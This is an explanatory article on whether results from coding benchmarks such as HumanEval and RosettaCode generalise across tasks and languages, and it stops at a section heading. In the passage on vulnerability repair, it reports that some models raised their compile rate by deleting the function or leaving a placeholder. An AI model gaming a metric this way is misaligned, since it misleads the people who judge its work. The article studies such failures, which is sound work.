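# How far results from one coding benchmark and one programming language generalise

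## What does it mean for a coding benchmark result to generalise?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs. Researchers measure how well they do this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks with an automatic check for each answer. A benchmark result generalises if it also holds in conditions that weren't tested, such as other tasks, another programming language, or a large software project instead of a single short function. Many studies test models on one collection of single-file programs in one language, then draw conclusions about language models and code in general. Some of these conclusions hold more widely and others don't, depending largely on the kind of conclusion.

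### One task, from prompt to score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, whose design many later benchmarks followed. The team, mostly at OpenAI, wrote its 164 Python problems by hand. One problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones in even positions. The model sees the function's first line and a short English description with three examples. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. The model has to write the rest of the function, which takes one line of code.

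*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), a paper on predicting benchmark scores, treats the prompt and the tests as the core of a code benchmark. Studying generalisation requires dividing the benchmark into more parts, because a result may depend on any part that stays fixed. In HumanEval, the task set is the 164 problems, the target language (the one in which the model must answer) is Python, and the prompt is the function's first line and description, plus a short header.

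Another factor is the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and feeds back the output. HumanEval has almost no scaffold. A script collects the model's text until the model starts a new function or class, and the model gets no second try. Even this script is tailored to Python, because it also stops at any new line that begins with a hash sign. Such lines are comments in Python, but C programs routinely use them to load libraries.

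Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the finished function has to pass all of them. The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because generated code can do damage.

That leaves the score. The usual one is pass@1, the share of tasks that the model's first answer solves. Answers vary from run to run, so Chen and colleagues drew *n* = 200 answers per task, counted the *c* answers that passed, and averaged over all tasks:

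$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio is the probability that *k* answers, picked at random from the *n*, are all failures. With *k* = 1 the bracket reduces to *c*/*n*, so pass@1 is the average pass rate across tasks. The largest Codex model, which Chen and colleagues were testing, passes `solution` with probability 0.17. It passes an easier task, adding one to every number in a list, with probability 0.9, and a harder one, undoing a cyclic shuffle of letters, with probability 0.005. Its pass@1 on a benchmark of these three tasks would be about 36%. Replacing the hardest task with a second one that it passes with probability 0.9 would raise the score to about 66%.

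At larger values of *k*, pass@*k* measures the chance that at least one of several answers passes the tests. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one try and 70.2% with a hundred, but a user could get the higher rate only by already having the tests to pick out a correct answer. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (Hasan, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for pass@*k* that amounts to 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which Chen and colleagues had shown to be biased. With 2 passes in 10 answers, it gives a pass@5 of 67%, where the unbiased formula gives 78%, although the two formulas agree at *k* = 1.

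### Internal, construct and external validity

Social scientists had to deal with narrow experiments long before there were language models. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, observe that most experiments are highly local, while their readers rarely care about that one local study. Following the psychologist Lee Cronbach, they describe an experiment by its units (who or what takes part), its treatments (what the experimenter compares), its outcomes and its settings. They mostly had people in mind, so fitting a coding evaluation into the scheme takes some judgement:

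| Part of the evaluation | In HumanEval | Element of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 164 short problems | Units |
| Model | Codex and its rivals | Treatment |
| Target language | Python | Setting |
| Prompt | First line and description | Setting, unless the study compares prompts |
| Scaffold | Almost none | Setting, unless the study compares scaffolds |
| Tests | 7.7 per problem on average | Outcome |
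| Score | pass@1 | Outcome |

The scaffold becomes the treatment when, for example, researchers test whether compiler feedback helps a model on tasks from RosettaCode, a public collection of programming problems. The target language could arguably count as part of the unit, since a problem that includes Python examples is already partly written in Python. Classing the language as a setting makes it easier to ask what happens when the language changes.

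A study is internally valid if the treatment caused the difference it measured, rather than something else that varied along with the treatment. Siegmund, Siegmund and Apel (2015), in *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering*, describe an experiment with unusually high internal validity. To test whether static type systems, which catch certain errors before a program runs, affect how long programmers take, Hanenberg built a new language and editor in versions that differed only in the type system. In coding evaluations, an obvious threat to internal validity is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. If one model has seen the answers, its lead over another is poor evidence of skill. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand for this reason, having found more than ten public repositories with solutions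 to problems from the competition site Codeforces. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that about 80% did not address contamination.

A benchmark has construct validity if its score measures what it is claimed to measure. Before HumanEval, researchers mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped so much that a better score need not mean more working programs. Passing tests is a far better measure of correctness, though how good depends on the tests. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) reports that HumanEval+, a later version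 of the same 164 problems, has an average of 774.8 tests per problem. Most benchmark builders don't seem to check how good their tests are. In Cao and colleagues' survey, 82.5% did not consider how much of the code their tests exercise.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for tasks, languages, models and settings that the study did not test. Siegmund and colleagues mention generalising to other programming languages, tasks and participants. Generalising can also mean applying a result from one case to another that is no broader, such as from C to Python. Shadish and colleagues give the example of a reader who knows how a preschool programme did in Memphis and wants to know how it would do in Dallas.

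Software engineering researchers often confuse external validity with realism. Of the 79 reviewers and editors in Siegmund and colleagues' survey, 51% preferred external validity and 20% internal validity, and several equated external validity with practical relevance. Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues (2026) asked 68 reviewers similar questions in a follow-up and still found disagreement about how to balance internal and external validity. They use a separate term, ecological validity, for how well results apply in real-world practice. A benchmark of real bug reports from a dozen Python projects is realistic, but its results may not hold in Go.

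Hasan and colleagues' study shows how easily construct and external validity get tangled. They tested 20 small models in seven languages, found no statistically significant differences between languages, and took this as a sign that such models generalise across them. But their PHP, Ruby and Go results come from a task in which the model describes existing code in English, with BLEU as the measure. Only in Python, JavaScript, Java and C++ did the models write or repair code that tests then checked. For three of the seven languages, then, the study has no evidence on code generation at all. (A non-significant difference may also just mean that the sample was too small to detect one.)

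### Levels, rankings and effects

Chen and colleagues' paper supports several kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. Codex's 28.8% solve rate on HumanEval is a score level. The finding that Codex beats GPT-J, an openly available model that solves 11.4%, is a model ranking. The rise to 37.7% after further training on correct standalone functions is a method effect, meaning how much a technique helps.

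Absolute scores are the hardest results to generalise. In the three-task example above, changing one task moved the score by 30 points. A pollster can estimate a national figure by sampling at random from a defined population, but there is no list of all programming tasks to sample from, and HumanEval is just the 164 that one team thought of. Rankings and method effects are more likely to generalise, because both sides of the comparison face the same tasks and an easy collection raises both scores. They may still not hold elsewhere. Codex gained its nine points from extra training on standalone functions, the form that HumanEval tests, so there is little reason to expect the same gain on programs with a different structure.

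Suppose models A and B take the same tasks in Python and in C. The pass@1 figures here are invented, with two possible outcomes for C:

| | Python | C, if the ranking holds | C, if the ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| Model B | 70% | 45% | 50% |
| A minus B | +10 points | +10 points | −10 points |

In the middle column, the ranking carries over from Python to C even though A's score drops by 25 points, from 80% to 55%, because A still leads by 10 points. In the right-hand column, A trails by 10 points in C. This is an interaction, meaning that the difference between the models changes with the language. Its size is the gap in Python minus the gap in C, or 10 − (−10) = 20 points. No amount of extra testing in Python would have revealed it.

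A reversal counts as an interaction whether one measures gaps in points or in ratios, but a smaller change may count on only one of these measures. If A and B scored 80% and 70% in Python and 40% and 35% in C, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 5, but A would still solve one seventh more tasks than B.

Shadish and colleagues argue that the conditions that matter most in practice are usually those that change the sign of an effect, not its size. The same table works for a method effect if A is a model with some technique and B is the same model without it. A developer can accept a technique that helps more in C than in Python, but one that helps in C and hurts in Python is a more serious problem.

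Small reversals may also be noise. On 164 tasks, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a two-point lead that flips between languages is weak evidence of a real change in ranking. About two thirds of the evaluations in Cao and colleagues' survey did not include repeated runs.

### Why short Python functions became the default

Codex was trained on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub, so Python was the obvious language to test it in. Standalone functions also suit a benchmark because a few lines can specify each one and a script can check it without any other setup. MBPP, another team's set of 974 entry-level problems from the same year, is also in Python.

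*Web-Bench* (2025), which introduces a web programming benchmark, lists the best-known extensions of HumanEval and MBPP to other languages: MultiPL-E, which translates both into 18 other languages, and two hand-translated versions of HumanEval. These extensions vary the language but keep tasks originally written for Python.

Cao and colleagues made the largest count of the languages used in benchmarks. Of their 672 benchmarks, 409 (61%) include Python, 229 Java and 160 C++. The paper prints 71.5% for Python, which fits a total of 572, a number that also appears in its text. *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (2025), a smaller survey, has the same order, with Python in 103 benchmarks, Java in 65, C or C++ in 60, and most other languages in fewer than 10.

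Neither survey's totals show how many benchmarks cover only one language. Cao and colleagues' three figures add up to 798, so at least 63 benchmarks must cover more than one of the three languages. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) has the most recent direct count of single-language datasets, but for the related task of reviewing proposed code changes. Of its 60 datasets from before the era of large language models, 35 (58%) cover one language, 11 cover more than one, and 14 have no language specified. For code generation itself, the closest equivalent is a small 2024 table by Paul and colleagues. Of its 14 well-known benchmarks, ten use only Python and two more each use a single other language.

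Benchmarks are becoming more varied. Cao and colleagues count 27 new benchmarks with Rust in 2024 and 29 in 2025, compared with only a few in all earlier years, while new benchmarks built around whole projects rose from 35 to 97. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) describe a similar change in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, a survey of systems that fix reported problems in existing software. The early benchmarks concentrated on bugs in Python libraries and developer tools, and the recent ones cover more languages and more kinds of software.

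## What does a study on RosettaCode, in C only, show?

In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) tested giving a language model a compiler's error messages and letting it try again. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. They published the paper in January 2026 and presented it in March at SANER (2026), a software engineering conference. All their tasks come from RosettaCode, and the models had to answer in C. The team chose C partly because it is common in embedded systems, the small computers inside machines, which matter to its industrial partners.

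### RosettaCode as a dataset

Rosetta Code is a wiki where volunteers have posted solutions to the same programming tasks in many languages since 2007, so that people can compare the languages. The copy that Kjellberg and colleagues used has 1,333 tasks and solutions in up to 976 languages. One task, "100 Doors", starts with a row of closed doors. The program toggles every door on the first pass, every second door on the second pass, and so on for 100 passes, and has to work out which doors end up open. Other tasks ask for a sorting algorithm, a game or a 3D animation. The solutions are single-file programs, and most tasks need ten functions or fewer.

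Nobody designed RosettaCode to test language models. Each task has an English description and some volunteers' programs, but no test script like HumanEval's. Nanz and Furia (2014), in *A Comparative Study of Programming Languages in Rosetta Code*, used an earlier copy with 745 tasks to compare eight languages. They judged 291 of the tasks too vague even for comparing the length of solutions. One only requires showing how to allocate and free memory. Many solutions didn't compile, so Nanz and Furia merged files, added missing library imports, fixed typos and tried several dialects of C until one worked. The C files they collected average 45 lines.

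Kjellberg and colleagues kept a task only if it had a C solution that compiled without repairs, which left 699 tasks, or 52% of the total. This filter ignores how the models perform, so it doesn't favour either side of their comparison, but it does change which tasks the results describe. In 2014, 85% of tasks had a C solution, so the compile requirement may have removed many tasks, although newer tasks may have attracted fewer C programmers. Solutions that need a graphics library, several files or special compiler settings would be the most likely to fail. Error messages are probably least useful on those tasks, since a model can't install a missing library. The compile rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on everything in RosettaCode that C can do. This doesn't matter to someone who only cares about small C programs that use standard libraries.

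### A loop around the compiler

The team tested 16 openly available models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). As a baseline, each model got one attempt per task. The prompt told the model that it was software that writes C programs and should provide only the code. A script then looked for code blocks (text between Markdown's code markers) and passed the first one to gcc, a widely used C compiler. If it found none, it treated the whole answer as code.

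With the compiler loop, the first attempt used the same prompt. If gcc rejected the program, the scaffold sent the model its program and the error message and asked for a fixed version in a Markdown code block. The loop stopped when a program compiled or after five attempts.

The compile rate rose for all 16 models, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, with a median of 13.5. The table shows seven of them. Its second column of rates comes from the team's counts of how many programs compiled at each attempt.

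| Model | One attempt, no compiler | Loop, first attempt | Loop, up to five attempts | Overlap of loop's programs with reference (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 93.8% | 99.9% | 0.416 |
| Phi-4 14B | 84.7% | 84.3% | 98.3% | 0.394 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 62.7% | 68.5% | 95.7% | 0.343 |
| Code Llama 7B | 48.2% | 46.4% | 78.8% | 0.303 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 34.5% | 38.2% | 0.217 |
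| Qwen 3 4B | 18.0% | 15.2% | 97.4% | 0.129 |
| SmolLM 2 135M | 2.9% | 2.1% | 12.7% | 0.124 |

The first two columns of rates should be the same apart from chance, because the model gets the same prompt and no compiler message in either case. They differ by 5.8 points for Qwen 3 30B, which is more than the smallest gain in the study. Measured from the loop's own first attempt, Gemma 3 1B gained 3.7 points instead of 5.3, and Llama 3.3 gained 6.0 instead of 7.9. These gains can't be negative, because the loop never discards a program that compiles, so their size is more informative than their sign.

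Most of the gain came in the early attempts. By the third attempt, all but the two smallest models had produced at least 92% of the programs they eventually got to compile.

### Why Qwen 3 gained so much

Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 4B made the 79.4-point gain, which is an odd result. On its first attempt in the loop, 106 of its programs compiled. On its second, 421 of the remaining 593 did. Since the model fixed 71% of its failures in one attempt, not knowing C probably isn't why it failed 85% of the tasks at first.

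The changes between attempts suggest a different explanation, that Qwen 3 4B's answers may well have been mostly reasoning in English. Between its first and second answers, Llama 3.3 changed about eight lines on average, and Qwen changed 338. Qwen's two answers had a BLEU overlap of zero, so it replaced the whole answer instead of repairing it. The task usually takes only a few dozen lines. Qwen 3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Kjellberg and colleagues don't mention switching this off. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), turning reasoning on lowered the first-attempt pass rate of the larger Qwen3 32B on HumanEval from 87.8% to 75.0%, because reasoning text got mixed in with the code.

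In Kjellberg's study only the repair prompt asks for a code block, so the second attempt may have succeeded largely because the script could then find the program. However, failures caused by missing Markdown fell by 35.7%, less than most other types the team classified, which is evidence against this explanation, although that count pools all 16 models. Adding the request for a code block to the first prompt would settle this. Until someone does, the largest gain in the abstract may be due more to formatting than to the compiler. Without the two Qwen 3 models, the largest gain is Code Llama's 30.6 points.

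### Compiling is not correctness

A model that answered every task with an empty main function, where a C program starts executing, would have a compile rate of 100% even though its programs would do nothing. None of the 16 models had a compile rate that high. The compile rate therefore has good construct validity for the claim that a program is valid C, but poor validity for the claim that it solves the task.

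The gap between the share of programs that compile and the share that behave correctly depends on the tasks. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both for programs in Structured Text, a language used to control factory machinery. Across eight models and several generation methods, 84.0% of programs compiled and 72.1% behaved correctly, so about one compiling program in seven was wrong. When the models wrote programs directly, the gap was under 4 percentage points for tasks with reference solutions of up to 20 lines and 24 points for those of more than 80 lines. These figures don't transfer to RosettaCode, but there is probably some gap there too.

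Optimising for the compile rate can also make programs worse. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix security flaws in 203 C and C++ functions and fed compiler errors back for three rounds. For a small DeepSeek-Coder model, the compile rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, but similarity to the human fixes fell. Some of the newly compiling answers had deleted the function or left a placeholder. This probably happened less with RosettaCode. Most of Kjellberg's models changed only a few lines between attempts, which looks like real repair. Also, gcc had to build a whole program, so a bare declaration would have failed.

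Nepal and colleagues also found that switching gcc to an older version of the C standard multiplied the compile rate of identical patches by 1.8 to 2.7. Kjellberg and colleagues don't give their gcc version or settings. Their comparison is still fair because both sides used the same compiler, but their 92.0% compile rate isn't comparable with rates from other studies.

To assess correctness, the team compared each program with RosettaCode's own solution. For most models, access to the compiler barely changed BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words, or CodeBERTScore, which compares programs using a neural network trained on C. The team concludes in the abstract that the compiler helped "without affecting the semantics of the generated program". This is too strong, because CodeBERTScore hardly responds to whether a program works. Its recall score, which reflects how much of the reference program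 the answer covers, was highest (0.780) for the two Qwen 3 models without the compiler, even though 82% of the 4B model's answers didn't compile. With the compiler, 97.4% of that model's answers compiled, but its score fell to 0.745.

The only direct evidence on correctness is a check by hand of three tasks out of 699: listing a directory, a puzzle about 100 prisoners, and a simulation of the Monty Hall game show problem. With 16 models, that makes 48 programs on each side:

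| | Without compiler | With compiler loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

The fall in incorrect programs is less impressive than it looks, because the team counted any program that didn't compile as incorrect, so a recognisable attempt could move to a better category just by compiling. All four extra correct programs come from the two Qwen 3 models. The other 14 models wrote 11 correct programs without the compiler and 11 with it. Three tasks are far too few to show whether the loop helps with correctness.

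Qwen 3 4B also did better in the hand check than its ROUGE score of 0.129 suggests. It was the only model to get all three checked tasks right with the loop. The other models that compiled more than 90% of tasks with the loop had ROUGE scores between 0.343 and 0.416. Qwen 3 4B's low score may come from extra text around the code, or from unusual but valid programs. Only tests on the other 696 tasks could show whether it writes C well.

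### One attempt against five

The baseline had one attempt and the loop had up to five. Because answers vary from run to run, a model that fails once may succeed on a second try even without feedback from the first. Kjellberg and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of the compiler messages and up to four extra attempts, as they acknowledge.

The problem was well known by then. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared models that repaired their own Python programs with models that used the same number of attempts to start afresh. The gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) showed how much the baseline matters, using small models and 378 Python tasks. Feedback from failed tests raised the pass rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 56.6% to 68.8%, but simply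 asking again, with the same limit on retries, raised it to 74.9%. Models that saw their failed program tended to copy it.

Stronger models seem to do better with feedback. Arimbur compared repair with fresh samples on HumanEval using Llama 3.3 70B, which is also in Kjellberg's study. The model's first answers passed 82.9% of tasks, repair with up to five attempts reached 93.3%, and five fresh samples reached 90.9%. Repair therefore gained 10.4 points over a single attempt but only 2.4 over fresh samples. The fresh samples also used a more random setting, so the 2.4-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Llama 3.1 8B did 3.1 points better with fresh samples than with repair.

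All three studies used Python and judged programs by tests. Compiler messages may be more useful than test results, because gcc usually names the line and the problem, whereas a failed test shows only that an answer is wrong. In Arimbur's data, models eventually fixed about 77% of errors from undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Fresh attempts might therefore explain less of the gain in C than they do in Python, but Kjellberg's design cannot show whether they do.

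Kjellberg and colleagues suggest giving the baseline five attempts in which it improves its previous program without compiler messages. Verma tested something close to this by telling the model only that its program was wrong. For models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, this worked worse than starting afresh. A fair test would need both a baseline that revises its previous program and one that starts afresh. The existing results might already provide part of the answer, because the baseline run and the first attempt in the loop are two separate tries at every task. Counting the tasks where at least one of them compiled would give a two-attempt baseline without running a model again.

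### Which errors fell, and on which tasks

The abstract reports that syntax errors dropped by 75% and undefined references, mostly calls to functions that don't exist or programs with no main function, by 87%. These figures cover only the group of tasks where access to the compiler most increased the number of models that succeeded. Selecting tasks this way is bound to overstate the overall improvement. Failures in that group fell from 948 to 334, or 65%, while the published compile rates imply a fall from about 5,260 to 3,070, or 42%, across all 699 tasks and 16 models.

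Some types of error fell more than others, and that pattern is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Answers with no code fell by 66.5%, answers in the wrong language by 43.6%, and Markdown errors by 35.7%. The team attributes the pattern to models doing well when the error message translates into a specific repair, which seems right. For example, a missing main function caused about two thirds of the undefined references, and it is easy to fix once gcc reports it.

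But some of these errors may come from the way RosettaCode words its tasks. "Prime decomposition" asks for a function that splits a number into its prime factors. Without the compiler, only 4 of the 16 models produced a program that compiled, and with it 13 did. A model that wrote only a function, as the task literally asks, would fail because gcc needs a complete program. On HumanEval the same answer would be fine, since the test script supplies the rest. The task also requires the function to work for numbers of any size, which standard C doesn't support directly. A program that used ordinary integers would break this requirement but could still compile, and so count as a success in the compile rate.

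Answers in the wrong language were the second most common failure in the baseline, after syntax errors. Most were in Python, followed by C++, even though the prompt said to write C. Models seem to default to Python, sometimes even when instructed otherwise. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), models that were free to choose used Python most in 23 of 40 cases where a faster language such as C or Rust would have suited the project better. The compiler's feedback isn't much help with this failure, because gcc parses a Python program as C full of syntax errors, and the repair prompt doesn't repeat the instruction to write C. Part of the loop's effect was therefore to get models to write C at all. A Python version of the study would have far fewer wrong-language answers to fix.

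The type of task had almost no bearing on how much the compile rate improved. RosettaCode's categories were distributed about the same way among the most improved tasks as in the whole set. The improvement had correlations of 0.118 with the length of the reference solution and 0.127 with the length of the description, so each accounts for less than 2% of the variation. This does not show that the result holds for all kinds of task, because nearly all the tasks are short, and a task that every model solves at the first attempt has no room to improve, however long it is. Correctness may also behave differently from compile rate, as it did for the factory programs of Chen, Hu and colleagues.

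### Which claims hold

Kjellberg and colleagues write that nobody should assume the effects hold in other languages, and that they haven't shown them for tasks with several files or many functions. They also expect the effects to depend on the compiler, because some compilers explain errors better than others. They don't discuss whether the models had seen the solutions in training, which is a real possibility because RosettaCode has been public since 2007.

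On short C tasks that gcc can handle without extra libraries, a loop that shows models their compiler errors and allows up to five attempts produces more compiling programs than a single attempt does. The loop should also help in other languages with compilers, because it keeps the first program that compiles, but the size of the gain may differ. Showing that the compiler messages caused the gain would require a comparison with the same number of attempts without those messages, and showing that the programs work would require tests.

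According to the paper's abstract, access to software tools is "essential" and reduces the need for large models. Staron, in *What happens if you give a compiler to an LLM…*, a summary on his blog, writes that tools like compilers can compensate for model size. The compile rates partly support this, since Qwen 3 4B reached 97.4% with the loop and Llama 3.3 70B reached 92.0% without it. But a large model can use a compiler too, and when Llama 3.3 had one, all but one of its 699 programs compiled. When both models have a compiler, the case for the small one depends on how many of its programs do what the task asked, and the study checked this for only three tasks.

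## Does a result on one dataset hold on another?

Kjellberg's team measured compile rates on one collection of short programs. A different collection could give a different result for at least three reasons: its tasks may be larger or harder, they may cover other subjects, and the models may or may not have seen the answers in training. RosettaCode is a useful first case because another well-known result came from it, and a sceptic later tested the same question on much larger tasks.

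### Token counts in RosettaCode solutions

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can hold only a limited number of tokens at once, and users usually pay by the token. A programming language that needs fewer tokens for the same program might therefore be cheaper for AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Around the start of 2026, Martin Alderson tried to measure this in *Which programming languages are most token efficient*. He had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, take a copy of RosettaCode from GitHub, suggest 19 popular languages, find the tasks with solutions in all of them, and count the tokens GPT-4 would split each solution into.

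The C solutions were the longest, at 2.6 times the length of those in Clojure, a compact relative of Lisp. Solutions in most dynamic languages, which check the types of values only while a program runs, were shorter than those in most static languages, which often require the programmer to write the types out. The exceptions were Haskell and F#, static languages whose compilers infer most types. Their solutions were nearly as short as the best dynamic ones. A reader then suggested J, a terse language for calculations on arrays, and its solutions averaged 70 tokens, compared with 109 for Clojure.

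Alderson warned that this was "not a scientific study", but the result spread widely. Turkovic (2026), who writes about Ruby, was pleased with how well Ruby did. In August, The D Blog's *Language Plasticity is More Important Than Ever* (2026) repeated the 2.6-fold gap. When Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about benchmarking, searched for the topic, Google's AI summary cited Alderson's post for the general claim that models use fewer tokens with dynamic languages.

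That claim has two problems. The first is construct validity. Alderson measured the length of finished programs that volunteers wrote, but an agent also uses tokens to read instructions, reason, run tests and fix mistakes. The second is the choice of tasks. A program of 70 or 109 tokens is only a few lines long, and requiring a solution in all 19 languages probably favoured simple, popular tasks even more.

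### A zstd decoder and a document converter

For his first task, in 2026, Luu had agents write a complete decoder for zstd, a data compression format, from its published specification. The agents worked without internet access and never saw the 34 tests. They all used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, the company's coding agent, at either "medium" or "ultra" effort, and Luu collected 40 programs per language at each effort level. He plotted correctness against cost and against time.

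Before looking at the results, he wrote down some predictions. He was 95% confident that the general claim about dynamic languages wouldn't hold, 98% confident that J's advantage wouldn't hold, and 60% confident that static languages would do somewhat better at ultra effort.

At medium effort, the mainstream dynamic languages were generally cheaper and more correct than the mainstream static ones, as Alderson's count would suggest. At ultra effort the results were mixed, though a couple of static languages did best and the better results included more static than dynamic languages. The extreme ratios disappeared at both levels, except that assembly (low-level code close to the machine) and relatively obscure languages did badly. J, the most compact language on RosettaCode, was one of these and a poor choice for writing a decoder. More popular languages tended to be both cheaper and more correct.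 Luu suspects that AI companies put little training effort into the obscure ones.

At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Clojure programs failed tests because they used a conversion that rejects byte values from 128 to 255. At ultra effort, 5 of 40 failed for this reason. A program that decodes compressed data handles such values constantly, but a short exercise may never use them.

The second task was to reproduce Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Luu adapted it from ProgramBench, a benchmark that asks agents to reverse-engineer existing software. This time the agents could see a set of tests, and he scored their work on different tests. Again, neither cost nor correctness depended much on whether a language was statically or dynamically typed. Obscure languages mostly did badly again, but Clojure did much better than it had on zstd, and assembly did much worse.

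One counterexample refutes a universal claim, and Luu has several, but they can't rank the languages because, as he points out, his evidence also comes from just a few tasks. He tried a third task, a board game with confusing rules, but agents scored about zero in every language, so it couldn't show a difference between them. Coding agents had built his test setup, and he had them fix over 100 bugs in it, many of which affected only some languages. For example, the Rust agents originally lacked a standard formatting tool, and the Zig agents had a very old compiler. He expects that other bugs remain. His tests also left out some costs. A quick check found memory errors in every C version of Pandoc, and fixing them would have made C considerably more expensive than Rust.

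Bugs like these can create a difference between languages where there is none. Luu examined another popular comparison, in which a programmer named Endoh had agents write a small version-control program. One test ran a file at a location where nothing existed. The first agent writing in Go put a link to its own program there, so in every later run, whatever the language, that test checked the Go program. The Rust runs had come earlier and failed. Endoh suggested that they might have failed because Rust is difficult, but Rust got a perfect score when Luu scored its programs properly.

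### The same programs, made more complex

Alderson and Luu differed in almost everything, including whether a model took part at all, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of task size. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) changed much less. Its tool, GeneBench, makes the Python programs in existing benchmarks more complex without changing their behaviour.

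It works like selective breeding. GeneBench applies one of 22 kinds of rewrite to a program, such as nesting a loop inside another, moving code into a separate file or adding a call to an outside library. It discards any version that fails the original tests or becomes too hard to read, keeps some of the most complex survivors, and rewrites those again, for up to an hour. The target is the complexity of the code in SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported problems from 12 real Python projects. For a program *P* with values *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>7</sub> on seven measures, such as depth of nesting, relative complexity is

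$$RC(P) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\min\left(\frac{C_i}{T_i},\,1\right)$$

where *T<sub>i</sub>* is the average of the same measure in SWE-bench. A program that matches or exceeds SWE-bench on every measure scores 1. GeneBench raised the average from 0.08 to 0.21, so the new programs are still a long way from real projects.

The team tested 13 models on 714 programs before and after the rewriting. The tasks were to predict a program's input from its output, predict its output, translate it into Java, and repair a bug.

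| Task (source of programs) | Average success before | Average success after | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the input (CRUXEval) | 56.7% | 49.6% | 14.9% |
| Predict the output (CRUXEval) | 57.2% | 46.2% | 23.6% |
| Translate to Java (Avatar) | 43.5% | 21.7% | 60.5% |
| Repair a bug (HumanEval) | 66.4% | 45.3% | 35.8% |
| Repair a bug (ClassEval) | 32.1% | 20.6% | 41.5% |

The last column averages each model's own percentage loss, which gives weak models a lot of weight. A 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model fell from 4.8% to 0.8% in translation, which counts as an 83% drop. The paper's headline average drop of 35.2% is therefore larger than what a user of a strong model would have noticed. The strongest models in the study lost less on average, with DeepSeek-R1 losing 7.3%, OpenAI's o4-mini 14.9% and GPT-4o 21.1%. All three are now old, and current models would probably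 lose less.

Rankings changed too. On the original HumanEval repair tasks, o4-mini solved 95.7%, DeepSeek-R1 92.7% and GPT-4o 83.5%. After the rewriting, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.0%, GPT-4o 76.8% and o4-mini 73.2%. o4-mini went from leading DeepSeek-R1 by three points to trailing it by almost 16, a gap too large to be noise on 164 tasks. But in four of the table's five rows, these three were the top models both before and after the rewriting.

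GeneBench's complexity is somewhat artificial. In the paper's example, a statistical test on six fixed numbers is added to a short function that trims a piece of text, and the program never uses the result. Complexity in real software usually serves some purpose. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand argue that GeneBench can still stand in for real projects, because models repaired 17.6% of 94 SWE-bench problems on average, close to the 20.6% for the rewritten ClassEval programs. But individual models' results differed widely between the two sets. GPT-4o repaired 47.9% of the SWE-bench problems and 21.0% of the ClassEval ones, while the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder repaired 10.6% and 38.0%.

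Code complexity predicts model failure better on some datasets than on others. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) reports that models failed more often on tasks with more complex code in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style problems, but found no such pattern in HumanEval or MBPP.

Two datasets could contain the same tasks and still give different scores, because difficulty also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *TaskEval*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 prompts for each task in two benchmarks and used five models' answers to estimate how hard the task was, on a scale from 0 to 1. All five models solved a task about generating a database query when given the benchmark's own prompt, which included an example that largely gave the answer away, but the task's difficulty across the 18 prompts was 0.75. On another task, checking whether a list is in order,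 all five failed with the original prompt, but the difficulty was only 0.17. The original prompt excluded lists with "more than 1 duplicate" of a number, and models did better when the prompt said that no number may appear more than twice.

### Subject matter

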